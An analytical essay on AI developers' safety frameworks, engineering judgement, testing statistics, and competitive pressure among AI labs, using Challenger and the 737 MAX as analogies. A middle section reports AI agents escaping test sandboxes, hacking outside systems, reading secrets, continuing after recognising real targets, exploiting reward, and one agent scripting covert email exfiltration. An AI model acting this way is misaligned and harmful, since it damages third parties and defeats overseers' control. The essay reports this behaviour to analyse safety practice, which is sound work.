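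Other developers' models can also serve as the baseline. When OpenAI's advisory group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that similar models from other companies already pose. OpenAI's framework also lets it weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

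One reason for such a clause is that refusing to give dangerous help protects few people if anyone can get the same help from a free model elsewhere, and it also blocks legitimate users. Another is that a strict company might lose its customers to a careless one, which could leave the public worse off.

Small increases in risk accumulate. If a developer lets each new model carry up to 10% more risk than the last, the risk after ten releases could be 2.6 times what it was at the start, even though every release stayed within the limit. The same can happen across companies. If ten developers each raise the existing risk by 5%, and each considers its own 5% too small to matter, the total rises by 63%.

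OpenAI's conditions prevent some of this. Because OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, it cannot start a race in which each company undercuts the other's safeguards. But it could still end up only slightly better than the least careful developer. If a rival's filters stopped 60% of attacks and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could in principle relax its own to 61% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is supposed to rule that out, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

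OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for some of its capability thresholds. It asks how much a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the baseline does not move, a series of small improvements will eventually cross the threshold. Developers could also compare the residual risk of each release with a fixed year or a fixed limit. They would then have to explain why total risk had risen, even when the latest model had added little.

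### How twelve companies' frameworks scored

Other companies also leave their limits vague, as OpenAI does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the documents of all twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, it gives a score, relevant quotations, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

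Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the AI company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Developers could therefore improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use, but would still fall well short of the full standard.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on every criterion |
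|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, meaning who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |

The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can borrow committees and audits from other industries, while methods for estimating AI risk are still under development. Most of the frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

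Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the study's term for a risk limit. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no way to measure them. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a stated limit, outsiders can't easily tell if a company weakens its standard. They found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic, the top scorer, has since dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

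The scores rate companies' documents, not the safety of their models, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. The criteria also draw on practices that nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop. A score of 18% means that someone reading the company's framework would struggle to predict what the company will do, or to show afterwards that it had broken a commitment.

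### Restraint and public consent

The best defence of this system is how the companies behaved in 2026. OpenAI delayed Astra, limited its most dangerous functions and held back its successor, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, although no law required any of these decisions. The safeguards were also expensive, with OpenAI estimating that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Altman wrote in August that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

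California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to submit their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to meet both sets of rules, and it presented its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond them (OpenAI, 2026). A company may therefore have a legal reason to keep the promises in its framework, but it still decides what most of those promises are.

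Voluntary restraint also varies between developers. In August, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Anthropic may have been right, but people outside both companies face the combined risk of their models and could not choose the more cautious policy for both.

Critics also object that the public learned of these decisions afterwards. OpenAI deserves some credit because it disclosed its doubts about Astra within a day, almost four weeks before the release, and published weaknesses it could have withheld. But it announced that the safeguards were sufficient only two days before the release, and it published the system card on release day. A hospital that feared attacks by Astra's users could read about the risk, but it had no formal way to object before OpenAI accepted that risk. A newspaper reported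 on GPT-6.1 Astra before the November post.

Developers could consult people in advance about the limit on risk even when they have good reason to keep a model's weaknesses secret, though a developer might call this impractical. OpenAI withheld the names of the programs that Astra had broken into because their makers might not have repaired them yet. That is a good reason to keep some of the evidence for the risk estimate confidential, but a much weaker reason not to consult people about the limit. They could say what chance of a serious attack they would tolerate, and in return for what benefits, without knowing which browser has a flaw.

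InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, and said that society should decide where those limits lie. They complained that OpenAI had put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Their proposal would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.

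## When engineering judgement is reliable

An engineer with nothing to gain from a release can still misjudge it. OpenAI's staff had to pick provisional warning scores for some of Astra's biological tests because nobody knew the right ones, and they could act in good faith and still not know whether they had picked well. Psychologists have studied for decades when trained people judge accurately, and have found that it depends as much on the work as on the person.

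### What expertise needs

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle a long disagreement between two schools of psychology. Klein admired experts such as the fire commanders he had studied, who usually thought of just one plan, pictured how it would go, and carried it out if they saw no problem. Kahneman was more suspicious of experts, partly because of his own record. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had felt sure he could tell which candidates for officer training would do well, but results from the officer school showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing.

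Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that reliable signs precede the event the expert is trying to predict, and the expert must have had long practice at reading those signs, with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows signs before it collapses. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could detect dangerous infections before the blood tests did, although they could not at first explain how. There are no such signs for share prices, so a trader can work for thirty years without getting better at predicting them.

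Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

Experts without real skill can feel just as sure as those who have it, so confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. Experts are also rarely skilled at every task in their profession. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging what customers owe a company but poor at spotting fraud. Engineers compare fairly well with other experts, because people whose work has standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes tend to know the limits of their competence.

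Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas engineers mostly calculate. But engineers rely on judgement when calculations and test results don't give an answer, which puts them in much the same position as the fire commander. Anyone who builds a product also needs a clear specification, because people cannot otherwise agree on whether a result was a failure, and repeated trials, because a single success may have been luck.

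### Bridges, chips and AI models

| Condition | Bridge | Chip | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular environment | Loads and materials follow well-understood physics | Circuits follow exact logic | A small change of wording can change the answer, and some users look for weak points |
| Clear specification | Span, load and lifetime | The correct output for every instruction | Partial, with many disputed cases |
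| Prompt feedback | Quick for swaying or cracking, slow for rare collapses | Quick in simulation, slower after manufacture | Quick for common errors, slow or absent for rare harms |
| Repeated trials | Few identical bridges, but many similar ones | Vast numbers of simulated operations, then many identical copies | Many conversations, but models and uses keep changing |

A bridge that holds 200 tonnes will also hold 100, so an engineer who is unsure of the load can build in a margin of strength. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this as one reason why people can trust a conventional structure more than tests alone would justify. Other reasons are that designers can test prototypes, keep the design simple, and change little from one design to the next.

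Designers who go beyond what they have built before lose some of this protection. London's Millennium Bridge, a slender footbridge, swayed so much under its first crowds in June 2000 that it had to close within days. But the engineers had excellent feedback, because they could see the fault at once, measure it, fit dampers, and send people across again to check that the fix worked.

Chips leave less room for error, because a design fault may give a wrong answer on only one particular input. Designers make up for this with an exact specification. They can work out the correct output for an instruction and repeatedly compare it with what the design produces before manufacture. Nvidia's heavy spending on verification makes sense largely because its engineers have an exact specification to check the design against.

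Like the chip, a general-purpose AI model is sensitive to small changes, but it lacks the chip's specification. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which small changes of wording made leading language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. A developer cannot guard against this by adding extra strength, as a bridge engineer would, because nobody knows what to strengthen. Nobody has written down the correct response to every request either, so two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a frank answer on drug doses was a failure.

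Even a clear specification can be wrong. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but what they had specified was dangerous, and 346 people died in the crashes of 2018 and 2019. The crashes therefore don't strictly contradict Levy and Perl, who write that no commercial airliner has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, aviation's main software standard.

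Developers get good feedback on common faults. If a new version of a chatbot gives clumsy answers, users complain the same day, and a developer who has read thousands of these complaints may be very good at predicting the next ones. The same developer may be just as confident when predicting whether a model would help someone make a weapon, but the skill doesn't carry over, because developers have had almost no chance to observe such an event.

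A developer's judgement that an AI product is safe deserves more trust when the product does one job, such as automatic braking, than when it is a general-purpose model. A braking system has a definite task, and engineers can describe most of the conditions it will meet. Levy and Perl use such a system to demonstrate a statistical method for putting an upper limit on how often a product fails, although the method covers accidental disturbances and not deliberate attacks.

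### What a clean test record proves

Judging test results by feel is risky even for specialists. Kahneman and Klein describe an early study in which Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked expert researchers, two of whom had written statistics textbooks, how many cases an experiment would need. The researchers followed their intuition and chose badly, although they knew how to calculate the answer.

Suppose a model causes a harm with probability p each time someone uses it. The probability of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen none can find the largest p that would give this result at least a 5% chance by setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the rule of three.

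A thousand tests without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 333. A developer needs about three million tests without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a million, or about 4.7 million if one test fails. The rule also applies to OpenAI's finding that Astra never attacked the security systems around its tests. If there were 300 such tests, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100.

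A large company may be able to afford three million tests, but the tests also have to resemble real use, both in the kinds of use they cover and in how common each kind is. Nobody knows these proportions in advance for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding new uses for it after release. What the model can do also depends on the prompts people write and the tools they connect to it. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so whole categories of use may be missing from the tests.

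Attackers cause a worse problem because they do not choose their requests at random. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who finds it can reuse it and pass it on to others, and for them the failure rate is close to 100%. Agents that share a system can also undermine the assumption of independence by telling one another what they have found. A new version of a model is partly a new product, so the old test results may no longer apply.

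Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much testing can show about the reliability of ordinary software that must almost never fail. Their main example is aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They used Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and adjust it using evidence. If the observer has no prior opinion and a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t).

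A program that has run without failure for a given time has an even chance of running that long again without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, for example, it has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. To have an even chance of another billion hours without failure, it must first run for a billion hours without failure under observation, which takes about 114,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than a century.

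Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often get fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

A developer's good track record is only limited evidence that its next product will be safe. If its methods have produced n successful products out of n, and there is no other evidence, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten models without a disaster, that is 11 in 12, so the eleventh has a 1 in 12 chance of failure. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for anyone who has other evidence. But the formula also assumes that the eleventh model is like the first ten, and developers build new models to be more capable.

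Littlewood and Strigini accept that extremely reliable software exists. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But people can know that a program is this reliable only after a great deal of use. One solution is to design systems that don't depend on a nearly perfect program. Under British nuclear guidelines, for example, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so they also had to rely on separate safety mechanisms.

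An AI developer can do the same by surrounding a model with filters, monitors and an isolated test environment. This works best if the layers fail independently, which they may not. When separate teams wrote their own versions of the same program, the versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs. An AI monitor may likewise miss the same things as the model it checks.

### Break-ins during tests

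On 21 July 2026, OpenAI said that its own models had broken into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to a test of their hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both set to refuse fewer requests than usual. OpenAI had run the test in what it called a "highly isolated environment", but the models still reached the internet.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), citing OpenAI's technical account, reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. The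 computer scientist Stuart Russell said OpenAI had lost control of "a big chunk" of its computing infrastructure.

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of these warnings could have led to an earlier response. The staff were presumably competent, but, like a fire commander who has never seen a building collapse, they had hardly any experience of what such an alert might lead to.

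This account of the warnings comes from OpenAI. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the attack, but OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. In the most serious case, a model obtained login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 real systems.

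Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment and also tested Astra, both mistakenly believed this. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of Anthropic's transcripts at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding nothing wrong.

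Jensen Huang's advice not to ship an unsafe product does not cover harm done during a test, as his interviewer pointed out. OpenAI never intended to release its research prototype. Sol was a product, but the tested version ran without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. Anthropic's models also ran without their usual filters, so a test may be more dangerous to outsiders than the later release.

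### Were these ordinary security faults?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had asked the models to break into a target and told them that everything around them was simulated, so they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. None of them deliberately tried to escape. The newest of the three models stopped on its own once it concluded its target was real, and the safeguards on Anthropic's released products would have blocked the behaviour.

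On this view, someone made a security oversight that engineers now know to check for. Other industries have learned from accidents in the same way. Anthropic also reacted quickly, stopping all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of the incidents and identifying all three by the next day.

But secure containment would not have changed how the other two models behaved once they were outside. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real system, and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

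CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its own case more harshly, as a failure of alignment as much as of security. Its training may have made the problem worse. In one run, agents whose proper tools were missing or broken learned to exploit weaknesses in their surroundings instead, and some received a reward for it. Some cheating would then have counted as success in the training scores, much as the typhoid doctor counted infections he had caused as correct predictions.

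Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix may introduce a new fault, and that only a long period without failures can show that it hasn't. OpenAI disclosed a possible example of such a fault on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts, which it never ran, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The company suspected, but wasn't certain, that the cause was training meant to help models resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads.

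The defence is convincing about isolation, which engineers know how to improve, and escapes through connections left open should become rarer. It is less convincing about the judgement that the isolation was adequate. Anthropic's first break-in went unnoticed for about three months, and the company found it only because a competitor's accident prompted it to check. Klein recommends an exercise called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. A team that imagined its test models had escaped onto the internet might have checked the connection before starting.

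### Too much caution

Poor feedback can also make developers overestimate a danger. In July 2025 OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon.

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that bears on that decision. They had 153 novices work on biology tasks in a laboratory, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This suggests the danger in 2025 was smaller than OpenAI had feared. The extra safeguards presumably also blocked some legitimate questions about biology.

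The trial does not prove that the precaution was a mistake. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so AI help could have doubled the true completion rate without the trial detecting it. OpenAI also had to decide before these results existed. A developer who thinks helping to make a weapon is far worse than refusing a student's question should expect some false alarms.

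The results also cannot show how much newer models would help a novice, or how much any model would help someone with training. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Such a trial takes months to run and write up, and developers release new models every few months, so the people judging a new model will usually have evidence only about an older one.

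## How money and rivalry affect the developer's decision

Even engineers with good evidence work for organisations with customers, deadlines and competitors, which can distort decisions about safety in three ways. A manager may overrule the engineers who know the product best. A schedule or budget may change what people accept as evidence. And a company that waits may lose money to one that doesn't, which puts pressure even on managers who agree with their engineers. Official inquiries into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX traced the pressures inside an organisation in unusual detail. Among AI developers, the argument is mostly about pressure from rivals.

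### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its solid-fuel boosters. A presidential commission led by William Rogers (1986) reconstructed how the decision to launch was made.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, held a teleconference with NASA, its customer. Forecasters expected freezing weather, and the boosters' rubber O-rings seal more slowly in the cold. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. After that launch, they had found soot that had blown past the O-rings. NASA's managers objected strongly. One said the recommendation appalled him, though he would not launch against Thiokol's advice.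 Another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

Thiokol's staff conferred in private for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. The commission concluded that the managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer, against the views of their own engineers. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the objections.

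The burden of proof had also shifted. A contractor normally had to show that a flight was safe, but Boisjoly and Lund both told the commission that this time the engineers had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't, because no shuttle had ever flown in such cold. The lack of data should have delayed the launch but became an argument for it, even though nobody had produced a new risk estimate or openly chosen a looser limit.

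The engineers could have made a better case with the figures they had that night. They looked for a link with temperature only among the flights that had damaged O-rings, and found no clear pattern. When the commission added the undamaged flights, the pattern was clear. All four launches at 63°F or below had caused damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

Thiokol's engineers had also accepted O-ring damage on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this the "normalization of deviance", because each flight that came back safely made the damage look more acceptable to both engineers and managers. Managers overruled engineers on the night before the launch, but for years before that both groups had mostly made the same mistake.

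### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that their estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. It lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

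Feynman's figures for the shuttle's main engines complicate the contrast between engineers and managers. NASA's engineers put the chance of failure at 1 in 300 and its managers at 1 in 100,000. But engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000, about 30 times lower than NASA's engineers did. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. These estimates came from conversations rather than a survey, so they prove little about engineers in general, but the manufacturer's engineers were evidently optimistic about their own product despite their training.

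Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. The managers may have wanted to reassure the government, which paid for the programme, or they may have believed the figure, which would mean they had hardly been talking to their engineers. Either way, the figure prevented anyone from making an informed decision about acceptable risk. An astronaut might reasonably accept a 1 in 100 chance of dying, but could not knowingly do so if the managers said the chance was 1 in 100,000.

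### What Boeing did not tell the regulator

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its rival Airbus began taking large orders for a more efficient version of the A320. To compete, Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the new plane without simulator training. It agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required such training, according to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

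The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Before each of the two crashes, which killed 346 people in all, that sensor gave a false reading and the software forced the nose down repeatedly.

The Federal Aviation Administration does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner, and the law lets it delegate the work. Employees chosen and paid by Boeing examined designs and approved them on the agency's behalf. The agency decided which parts its own specialists would review and delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing. The arrangement depends on those employees telling the agency when something important changes.

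Some agency staff did not get facts they needed about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the agency about the test. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful and allowed it to act at low speeds. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the agency's flight-test staff knew of this change, but key certification engineers and the specialists who set pilot training did not. Those specialists agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

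Cost influenced how Boeing planned to describe MCAS to outsiders. Staff noted at a meeting in 2013 that presenting it as a new function could bring more certification work and training, so they planned to describe it as part of an existing system. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who acted for the agency said they had perceived undue pressure.

Boeing's engineers had a mixed record. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble through MCAS, which turned out to be the right question. But engineers also did the analysis that assumed a four-second response. The National Transportation Safety Board found that this assumption followed the regulator's guidance, so independent engineers under no commercial pressure might well have used it too.

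Both cases show that an engineer's judgement can change or disappear before it reaches the person who relies on it, but not that engineers would decide well if managers left them alone. We also can't learn from them how often managers are wrong to overrule engineers, because governments hold inquiries after disasters, and nobody investigates a launch that engineers opposed and that went perfectly. At OpenAI, the chief executive can decide on a release without the company's safety advisory group. No public evidence shows that he has ever overruled the group on a release, but an outsider who read only the final decision might not be able to tell.

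### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control them. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and Meta's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that 1,224 people signed and that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text.

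According to The Decoder, the signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down if necessary, but they did not ask for a pause. They said this effort was needed because every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' choice to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory. Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers would each earn $10 billion if both took an extra year over safety. If only one takes the year, it earns $2 billion and its rival earns $15 billion. If neither does, accidents and lost trust leave each with $6 billion. A developer therefore earns more by rushing whatever its rival does. It earns $15 billion instead of $10 billion if the rival waits, and $6 billion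 instead of $2 billion if the rival rushes. So both rush and earn $6 billion each, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had waited.

If customers punished an unsafe release severely enough, rushing would no longer be profitable and the dilemma would disappear. The dispute is therefore partly a factual one about how much a developer loses by waiting and how much it loses by causing harm.

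### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic changed its rules because of competition. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors were doing. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

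Anthropic reasoned that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that had stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a plan for improving its safeguards.

If a company would break an unconditional promise under pressure, it is better to say so beforehand. But the new condition releases Anthropic from its promise when the race is close, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If every developer adopted the same rule, only a clear leader would have to stop, so in a close race there might be no developer who had to.

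Seven months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself called for a slowdown, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in a more capable system. He feared that a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He thought that even one or two extra years spent on making models behave as intended would greatly reduce the danger. He said Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, outside staff with access like an employee's, without waiting for anyone else, but that limiting the pace of progress would require cooperation from other developers and probably the government. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes a passage in which he called regulation the most effective method because it would also cover companies unwilling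 to cooperate.

Amodei thinks that rivalry can make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he had asked new recruits to tell the employers they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He said that after a few recruits did this, the other companies became much more interested in those practices. He called this a "race to the top", but conceded that it works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that a race to the top is not worth it if the top is still not safe enough.

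Money also makes calls for restraint harder to believe. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reported that Anthropic was preparing a share sale expected to raise $100 billion, and that critics thought a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. He also objected to letting the industry police itself. An executive who stands to gain from both speed and a jointly agreed slowdown may be sincere in recommending either, but outsiders can't infer much from his recommendation.

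### "Companies with agency"

Jensen Huang disagreed with the employees' premise. He told Ezra Klein that the labs are "companies with agency", meaning that nobody can make them release anything. Tom's Hardware reported that he rejected the idea that some 400 million Americans were pushing the labs to launch untested products. Dina adds that, in Huang's experience, no chief executive had previously sought an exemption from antitrust or liability rules in order to slow down.

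Huang is right that pressure does not remove responsibility. A company that releases a dangerous product because it fears a rival has still chosen to release it, just as Thiokol's managers chose to sign. But the employees were worried about other companies and countries, and more about the speed of research than about any particular launch. They had not said that the public was demanding unsafe products. A developer that can hold back a finished model for a month may still be unable to slow its research for two years without falling behind.

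Developers' behaviour in 2026 partly supports him. Besides its August pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training again in September, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic, which had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview, announced in August that it had halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No rival had promised to do the same.

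These decisions show that a leading developer can afford to stop for weeks, but not that it could stop for a year. The pauses in training and testing also followed security failures that might have been more damaging to ignore. OpenAI's leaders complained that pausing had put the company at a competitive disadvantage. They may have exaggerated, but a developer that believes this will probably hesitate longer before pausing again.

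In an essay for Persuasion (2026), Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology takes the opposite view from Huang. She argues that developers are responding rationally, not maliciously, to a system that rewards progress now and leaves the consequences for later. But she and Huang agree that developers should be liable for the harm they cause, which would make rushing less profitable.

### The unilateralist's curse

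Even if developers felt no commercial pressure and cared only about the public good, they could still release dangerous products too often, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). The problem arises whenever several parties can each take an action alone, and one of them acting is enough to affect everybody. Each party makes some error in judging whether the action is good, and the one that errs most on the optimistic side tends to act, which decides the matter for everyone.

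If five developers could each release the same kind of dangerous model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five would judge correctly would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least one would release the model would therefore be about 41%. To bring that down to 10%, each developer would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 2%.

The same arithmetic supports Anthropic's argument that pausing alone achieves little. If one of the five withdrew, the chance that at least one of the other four would release the model would still be 34%. If competition made all five slightly more willing to believe good news, so that each had a 15% chance of error, the chance that at least one would release it would rise to 56%.

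However, the developers are unlikely to err independently, because they use similar training methods and many of the same tests, and some hire the same contractors. The contractor Irregular, for example, tested Astra for OpenAI and also ran the environment from which Anthropic's models reached the real internet. A flaw in a shared test could mislead everyone who relies on it.

The table shows what happens as the developers' errors become more correlated. Each developer has a 10% chance of error in every row. In the middle row, a common flaw causes all five developers to err together 5% of the time, and separate mistakes account for the rest of each developer's errors.

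| The developers' errors | At least one judges the model safe | A majority do | All five do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Partly shared | 28% | 5% | 5% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Shared errors make it less likely that at least one developer releases the dangerous model, but more likely that all of them do. They also reduce the benefit of consulting other developers. A rule that three of the five must agree before anyone releases the model would cut the risk from 41% to under 1% if their errors are independent, but it wouldn't reduce the risk if their errors are identical, because all five would vote the same way.

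Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position be less willing to act alone. They can pool their evidence, follow the group's decision, or treat the others' reluctance as a warning. Suppose that safe and dangerous models are equally common, and that each developer judges either kind correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. If four developers judge a model dangerous and a fifth judges it safe, the odds are 729 to 1 that the model is dangerous. The fifth developer should distrust its own tests, even if they seem good to it.

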